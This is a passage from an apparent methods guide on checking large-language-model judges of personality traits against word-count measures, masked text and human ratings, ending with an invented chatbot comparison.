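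Comparisons with people's own reports can look much better. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, language models rated signs of mental illness in short diaries. Their ratings correlated with self-reports at .42 on average, and the ratings for each domain correlated more strongly with self-reports for that domain than with those for other domains. This agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two programs that read the same diary, because misreading the diary's wording can't affect the self-reports.

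Most patterns have more than one explanation:

| Pattern | What it can mean |
|---|---|
| High agreement on the same trait only | Both methods track the trait, or both rely on the same misleading cue |
| High agreement across different traits | A shared general impression, an effect of length, or persona prompts that changed several traits together |
| Weak agreement, close to the product rule | An accurate judge and a mediocre word measure, or two poor measures with some shared error |
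| No agreement | Either method fails on this kind of text, the trait hardly varies, or there are too few texts |
| Negative agreement | A reversed scale, or a cue that one method misreads |
| Same ranking, different averages | At least one method scores everyone too high or too low |

### Using a weaker tool to check a stronger one

There is good evidence that language models interpret text better than dictionaries do, so a critic could argue that a disagreement between them shows only the dictionary's errors. GPT's correlations with human ratings of the headlines were about two to three times the dictionaries', even though the dictionary scores already reversed emotion words that followed a negation. In *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text Using the Word Embedding Projection* (2026), a simple dictionary for physical state found a match in only 9.7% of 536 short texts.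 Its scores correlated with human ratings at .16, compared with .85 for a method that used word embeddings. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026) says that research on depression has not established that LIWC improves predictions once modern language representations are available.

These comparisons may exaggerate the gap for personality. Rathje and colleagues note that LIWC's developers did not necessarily design it to match human coders, and that its validation rests on people's behaviour and self-reports. The simple dictionary did much better at measuring how specific people's goals were, with a correlation of .73. Yang and Li's regression used data from only 374 people, about half the number that Eichstaedt and colleagues needed to find ten useful LIWC categories. GPT-5.4 did much better than LIWC on extraversion (.46 against .09), but LIWC was slightly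 ahead on conscientiousness (.11 against .09). Judges can do better when the text suits the task. Matšenas and colleagues found correlations of .38 to .58 after a chatbot asked people questions designed to bring out each trait, though with only 33 participants.

For single texts, however, the critic is largely right. Suppose a judge correctly sorts authors into high and low on a trait 70% of the time and a word measure does so 63% of the time, which corresponds to validities of about .60 and .40. If their errors are independent, the judge is right in 80% of the cases where they agree and 58% of those where they disagree, so the judge is still more likely to be right when the word measure contradicts it. Agreement is weaker evidence if they share errors. If the word measure is wrong on 60% of the judge's errors instead of 37%, agreement raises the chance that the judge is right from 70% to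 only 74%.

A weak measure is more useful for comparing groups of replies. Suppose the same judge rates one chatbot's replies as half a standard deviation more agreeable than another's. If the difference is real, a word measure with a validity of .40 should show a difference of about .33 standard deviations. With 200 replies from each chatbot, the standard error of that difference is about .10. If the word scores show no difference, chance is an unlikely explanation, even though the word measure is much less accurate on any one reply.

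Work on judge models also suggests that a weaker tool can add information. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated at .42 between leading models from different companies, but at only .07 between a leading model and a small open one. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%). A weak judge may therefore help find errors even if its vote should count for less. Such help matters more as models improve, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* both report that more capable or accurate models make more similar mistakes.

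Simple counts can also show where a judge model makes mistakes. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a short chat message. The researchers used 34 text properties, such as length and readability, to predict both the true author and the models' answers. For most models that had been through the later stages of training, the two predictions correlated negatively, at about −.5 to −.6. For instance, human messages in this collection had more long words, but Gemma 3 12B treated long words as a sign of AI. The researchers could identify such mistakes because they knew who had written each message, but personality research on model-written text has no such answer key.

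Without one, a systematic difference shows that the methods disagree but not which is wrong. In the chatbot example, the more agreeable chatbot might accept correction gracefully without using any of the words that the measure counts. The word measure would then miss a real difference, and its validity on these texts would be far below .40. If a dictionary matches almost nothing, as in the texts about physical state, most authors get the same score however the judge rates them. The word measure may also be biased. For example, it could overrate formal replies, and adjusting the judge to match it would then make the judge's ratings worse.

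The check fails when the word measure and the judge model share a bias. If both score politeness as agreeableness, the word scores will show the expected difference of .33 and appear to confirm the judge's ratings. Human raters can catch these shared errors, but only if researchers send them texts on which the two methods agree as well as texts on which they disagree.

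## Testing a judge model with word counts and masked text

Word measures can also test a judge model without producing a trait score. A researcher can measure a simple feature of each text, such as its length, and see how closely the judge's ratings follow it. The researcher can also remove some of the words and rerun the judge. Removing polite phrases, for example, might reveal a bias that the judge shares with a word-based trait score.

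### How closely judges follow length

Contreras compared human and judge ratings with simple text measures. The study used 25 language models from 17 developers. Each model replied five times to each of 20 everyday messages, which gave 2,500 replies. One user asked how many litter boxes two cats need, and another had found unfamiliar pills in a teenager's backpack.

The ratings covered responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness (holding back from a request) and verbosity, five traits that Contreras had derived from the models' answers to statements about chatbot behaviour. For verbosity, raters judged the statement "The AI provided more information than what was asked for" or a reversed version of it. Each of the three judge models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated all the replies except those by models from its own developer. A group of 151 people gave 906 sets of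 ratings for a sample of 300 replies.

A program then computed six text measures. It counted words, formatting marks such as headings and bullet points, and exclamation marks. It also searched for three lists of phrases: disclaimers ("keep in mind"), offers of more help ("let me know") and refusals ("I am not able to"). Contreras averaged the results for each model, so every correlation in the table is based on 25 data points, one per model.

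| Text measure | Trait | Human ratings | Judge ratings | Models' self-descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | Verbosity | .44 | .87 | .12 |
| Disclaimers | Verbosity | .41 | .48 | .26 |
| Offers of more help | Verbosity | .18 | .17 | .35 |
| Formatting | Responsiveness | .11 | .00 | .09 |
| Exclamation marks | Responsiveness | .06 | .05 | −.41 |
| Refusal phrases | Guardedness | −.42 | .05 | .39 |

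Word count accounts for about three-quarters of the variance in the judges' verbosity ratings, but only a fifth of the variance in people's ratings. Contreras presents this as an example of verbosity bias, the tendency of judge models to let length influence their verdicts.

The two correlations are weaker evidence of a bias than they appear, because length is a reasonable cue for this question. All the models answered the same messages, so a model that used twice as many words probably did include more than the user asked for.

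The human ratings of verbosity were also noisy, with a reliability of only .31. Correcting for this raises their correlation with word count from .44 to about .79 (.44 ÷ √.31). People may therefore have followed length almost as closely as the judge models did, though the reliability figure is itself a rough estimate.

Length makes the agreement between judges and people less impressive. Their verbosity ratings correlated at .53, but they would still correlate at .38 (.87 × .44) if length were all they had in common. With length held constant, the correlation falls to about .33, which is not distinguishable from zero with a sample of only 25 models. A program that only counted words would have matched people's ratings nearly as well (.44) as three leading language models did (.53).

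### When length is a bias

How closely judges' decisions track length depends on what they are asked. Across single replies, the judges' responsiveness ratings correlated with word count at .13, compared with .23 for people's ratings. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 judges, including all three that Contreras used, choose the better of two answers. Each judge's choices correlated with the difference in length at about .01 or less.

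Those values are surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs of answers, chance alone would typically shift a correlation by about .02, so something in the calculation may have cancelled part of the effect. Norman and colleagues warn that their result covers only one set of instructions and one way of measuring the effect of length.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of the same judges with pairs of answers designed to isolate the effect of length. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The scores were .44 for Llama 3.3 70B, .40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, .24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −.04 for GPT-4o and −.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Norman and colleagues had found correlations below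 .004 for all five.

Soumik also included 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off copy of the longer one. The judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, so they could recognise when extra length was useful.

Formatting had an even larger effect than length. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred the one with headings and bullet points to the one in plain prose, with bias scores of .40 to .76. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four judges chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average.

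These experiments tested judgements of quality, but the same design would work for personality. A researcher could pad a reply with neutral information and see whether the judge rates the reply's author as more agreeable. People would also need to rate the padded reply, because the extra information might make it seem more helpful to them too.

### A refusal list that failed

In Contreras's data, models that used more refusal phrases seemed less guarded to human raters, with a correlation of −.42. Noisy ratings probably don't explain this, because people rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait. Contreras suggests that the list of refusal phrases picked up polite deflections. The messages were meant to bring out degrees of caution, and few called for an outright refusal.

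Another possible reason is the list itself, which includes advice to consult a doctor and mentions of emergency services. One user asked how magic mushrooms might help with depression, and a full answer would probably recommend talking to a doctor. The list would count that answer as a refusal, though a human reader would see that the model had engaged with the question. The list also includes "I can't", so it would match "I can't thank you enough" in the Mother's Day card another user requested.

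Without human ratings, this list could have misled researchers in two ways. Judges and people agreed most on guardedness (.63), but the list was almost unrelated to the judges' guardedness ratings (.05), so the judges would have appeared to fail. The list also correlated at .39 with how guarded the models said they were, which would have looked like support for those self-descriptions, although people's ratings did not support them (−.14).

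### Agreement that length does not explain

Text measures can also rule out explanations for a correlation. The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated much more strongly with the judges' ratings (.53) than with people's ratings (.18). This difference could arise if models that call themselves responsive also write long, enthusiastic, heavily formatted replies and judges reward that style. But when Contreras held word count, formatting and exclamation marks constant, the correlation with the judges' ratings rose to .67, and the agreement between judges and people barely changed.

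Contreras suggests that the models and the judges may have learned the same idea of how a helpful assistant sounds. The controls cannot rule this out, because they cover only features that a program can count easily. For example, a judge might reward replies that begin by naming the user's worry, whatever their length.

The finding is tentative. Some of the 25 models share a developer and probably much of their training, so they provide less information than 25 unrelated models would. The difference between .53 and .18 was barely significant (p = .042) and would not stay significant after a correction for testing five traits. Contreras also found that an earlier version of the analysis had scored some questionnaire items in the wrong direction, and correcting this weakened the result. The text measures were added later to the study plan, so their results are exploratory.

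### Masking what people write about

Contreras's text measures show which features are associated with a judge's ratings, but not whether the judge needs them. Harbison and Goel tested this more directly by hiding much of what people had written about. Their program keeps function words, punctuation, emoticons, and words from selected Empath and NRC categories, such as joy, anger and thinking. It replaces everything else, including numbers, with underscores, so "I've learned over the past few years" becomes "I've learned over the \_ few \_".

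GPT-5.4-mini labelled the writers of 2,468 student essays as high or low on each Big Five trait, once from the full essay and once from the masked version. The table compares the model's labels with the writers' questionnaire results, using correlations and chance-corrected agreement (kappa).

| Trait | Correlation, full text | Correlation, masked text | Kappa, full text | Kappa, masked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
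| Openness | .168 | .158 | .124 | .145 |
| Conscientiousness | .220 | .121 | .220 | .119 |
| Extraversion | .187 | .147 | .187 | .144 |
| Agreeableness | .151 | .150 | .135 | .136 |
| Neuroticism | .115 | .083 | .044 | .026 |

For conscientiousness, about 61% of the labels were right before masking and 56% afterwards. In a sample of this size, chance could typically shift the difference between two correlations by up to about .03, so only the fall for conscientiousness is clearly larger than chance would produce. The judge may have relied on words about work, study or plans, many of which the program removed.

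The gap between correlation and kappa for neuroticism reveals another problem. Half of the writers were high on the trait, and in that case

kappa ÷ correlation = 2√(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of writers whom the judge labels high. The ratio of .044 to .115 means that the judge gave about 96% of the writers the same label. A small correlation can survive when a judge hardly distinguishes between people at all, which is a good reason to report both figures.

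Masking had a different effect on students' introductions to an online class, which had asked about their hobbies, among other things. Judges could detect extraversion in seven of ten combinations of model and prompt before masking, but in only two afterward. For GPT-4o-mini, the correlation fell from .226 to .062. With single Facebook statuses, only 4 of 50 correlations were significant even with the full text, and chance alone would produce two or three, so there was little signal for masking to remove.

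The mask was also fairly light. On average, 471 of an essay's 672 words remained, and these still showed much of the writer's mood and sentence structure. The Facebook statuses kept only about 10 words each, too few to show much about anyone. Harbison and Goel ran most of the tests once, and only one model labelled the full set of essays.

### Why a surviving signal does not show what the judge used

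The correlation for agreeableness stayed at .15 without most of the topic words. Harbison and Goel conclude only that the judge can recover this much information from the words that remain. The result does not show that the judge was relying on function words and emotion words when it had the full text.

Suppose a student writes that she loves her Saturdays volunteering at an animal shelter. Given the full text, a judge model might rate her as agreeable because she volunteers. Masking removes "volunteering" and "shelter" but leaves "loves", so the model may give the same label based on different evidence.

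The judge's labels can also change while their correlation with a trait stays the same. Two sets of labels that each correlate .15 with a trait can match each other closely or hardly at all. Comparing the labels essay by essay would show how many had changed.

A fall in accuracy can also mislead, because text full of underscores looks unlike normal writing. Harbison and Goel acknowledge that this may disrupt the judge. Masking the same number of words at random would help separate the effect of losing topic words from the effect of damaged text.

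A similar problem arose in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers that see only the second sentence can beat chance, so researchers suspected that models given both sentences were ignoring the first. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, edited the context so that the right answer changed. Models given the full text could take the new context into account, even though the remaining text pointed strongly to the old answer. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models do rely on only part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

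The equivalent test for a personality judge changes one kind of evidence and leaves the rest alone. A researcher could change "loves her Saturdays" to "spends her Saturdays" and keep the mention of volunteering. If the agreeableness rating drops, the judge was using the emotion word. Human readers should also rate both versions, since the edit may change how the writer comes across to them.

### Letting the model choose what to remove

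Harbison and Goel decided in advance which words to keep, while Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *PsyTEx*, let each model identify its own evidence. They asked five models how a trait appears in writing, then had each model mark the matching passages in people's texts. They deleted those passages and asked the model to rate what was left. If a model relies on the passages it marked, its ratings should change.

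Average accuracy on student essays was 52% to 57% with the full text and 51% to 57% without the marked passages. Bhandarkar and colleagues conclude that the passages had little impact on the ratings. But accuracy can hide large changes in the labels, as it did for GPT-4o:

| GPT-4o on conscientiousness | Full essay | Marked passages removed |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers labelled correctly | 71% | 15% |
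| Low scorers labelled correctly | 49% | 93% |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 54% |

Without the passages, GPT-4o labelled nearly everyone low. The deletion strongly affected its labels, although the passages had done little to make them accurate. Part of the change may have occurred because the texts were shorter and contained less evidence of any kind. Deleting random passages of the same length would test this. Mistral, in contrast, labelled more people high on openness after the deletion.

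The labels can also change when the text stays the same. Bhandarkar and colleagues varied details of the procedure, such as the order of the traits in the prompt, and found that the models' decisions changed about 20% to 40% of the time. They ran these checks only on the four open models, so the figure may not apply to GPT-4o. Random changes would also go in both directions, whereas GPT-4o's labels shifted toward low.

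Models sometimes mark passages that are evidence for the opposite end of a trait. ChatGPT marked a writer's account of feeling deeply for a grieving father under "lack of empathy", then explained that the writer was showing empathy. Bhandarkar and colleagues accepted such passages because empathy is still relevant to the trait. However, counting marked passages as signs of psychopathy would have moved this writer's score in the wrong direction.

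Bhandarkar and colleagues also used LIWC to check whether the marked passages reflected personality. In these passages, social words and positive emotion words correlated with extraversion, and polite words with agreeableness, as earlier research would suggest. However, the size of the correlations is unreliable because the researchers repeatedly drew five texts, one for each trait score from 1 to 5, and averaged only the statistically significant correlations. With five texts, only a nearly perfect correlation can meet their significance threshold, so the average is bound to look strong.

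Choosing the words in advance, as Harbison and Goel did, keeps the test independent of the judge's account of its evidence. Bhandarkar and colleagues' approach is more useful for testing that account. Only asking the judge for explanations is a weaker test. When Harbison and Goel told GPT-4o-mini to rely on linguistic patterns, the share of its explanations that mentioned topics or personal background fell from 50% to 32%, but this does not show that the model chose its labels differently.

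### A cross-check from start to finish

An invented example shows how to use these tests together. A bank wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot comes across as more agreeable than the old one. Both versions will answer the same 300 customer messages, so that a difference in topic or genre isn't mistaken for a difference in personality. The messages are divided equally between complaints, factual questions and requests for advice.

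The team fixes its word measures before running the judge. It chooses three equally weighted lists: courtesy phrases, positive emotion words, and phrases that acknowledge a problem, such as "I see why". It leaves out swear words because neither chatbot ever swears. The team also chooses a list of words about checking and planning to measure conscientiousness. It decides to drop any list that correlates below .15 with human ratings.

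Next, five people rate each of 200 pilot replies without knowing which version wrote them. Courtesy phrases and positive emotion words each correlate with rated agreeableness at .30. The third list correlates at −.10, because the chatbots often write "I see why you're asking" just before they refuse a request. The team drops that list, as previously agreed. Together, the two remaining lists correlate with human ratings at .40, and the judge's ratings correlate with them at .60. For conscientiousness, the correlations are .35 for the word list and .50 for the judge.

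The team also has the judge rate the pilot replies three times to check that its scores are stable. Stability is necessary but proves little on its own. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, the model Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly (.99), yet it favoured one of the two answer positions, choosing it about 69% of the time.

In the main comparison, the judge rates the new version 0.60 standard deviations higher on agreeableness. But the new replies average 180 words and the old ones 120. Among replies by the same version to the same kind of message, the judge's rating rises by 0.20 standard deviations for every 50 extra words. The 60 extra words therefore account for 0.24 of the 0.60 difference, leaving 0.36.

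This adjustment could remove a real difference if agreeable replies are longer because they deal with the customer's worries. To check, the team pads 50 old replies to 180 words with neutral information about the bank. The judge's ratings rise by 0.25 while human ratings stay the same, so the adjustment looks fair. The remaining lead is also similar for complaints, factual questions and advice.

The team can now calculate the difference in word scores to expect if the judge's adjusted lead is real. It divides the lead by the judge's correlation with human ratings, then multiplies the result by the word measure's correlation with those ratings. For agreeableness, this is 0.36 ÷ .60 × .40, or 0.24. The table shows the results for both traits after the adjustment for length.

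| Trait | Judge's lead for the new version | Expected difference in word scores | Actual difference in word scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

With 300 replies from each version, the standard error of a difference in word scores is about 0.08. The agreeableness result fits the judge's rating, but the conscientiousness result is more than three standard errors too low. In the pilot, the judge's ratings of the two traits correlated at .65, compared with .20 for people's ratings. The new version's generally good impression may therefore have raised the judge's rating of its conscientiousness, and could have raised the agreeableness rating too.

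The team then tests a cue that both methods might share. It removes only the courtesy phrases from the new replies and runs the judge again. The adjusted lead falls from 0.36 to 0.12. The judge's ratings had depended heavily on courtesy, which is also half of the word measure, so the match between 0.24 and 0.26 is weaker evidence than it first seemed.

Finally, three people read 60 of the original replies without seeing any scores. In 20 of them, the judge's rating is high and the word score is low. Most of these plainly admit a mistake by the bank and correct it, and the readers find them agreeable although they contain few of the listed words. Another 20 have a high word score and a low rating from the judge. The judge's low ratings are right here, since many of these replies thank the customer warmly and then ignore the question.

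Both scores are high for the last 20 replies, which the team included to catch errors that the two scores share. The readers find 11 of these replies polite but not especially agreeable. The team can report that the new version is more courteous, but it needs human ratings of a random sample of replies from both versions before claiming that customers will find the new one more agreeable. The team should drop the claim about conscientiousness unless those ratings support it.
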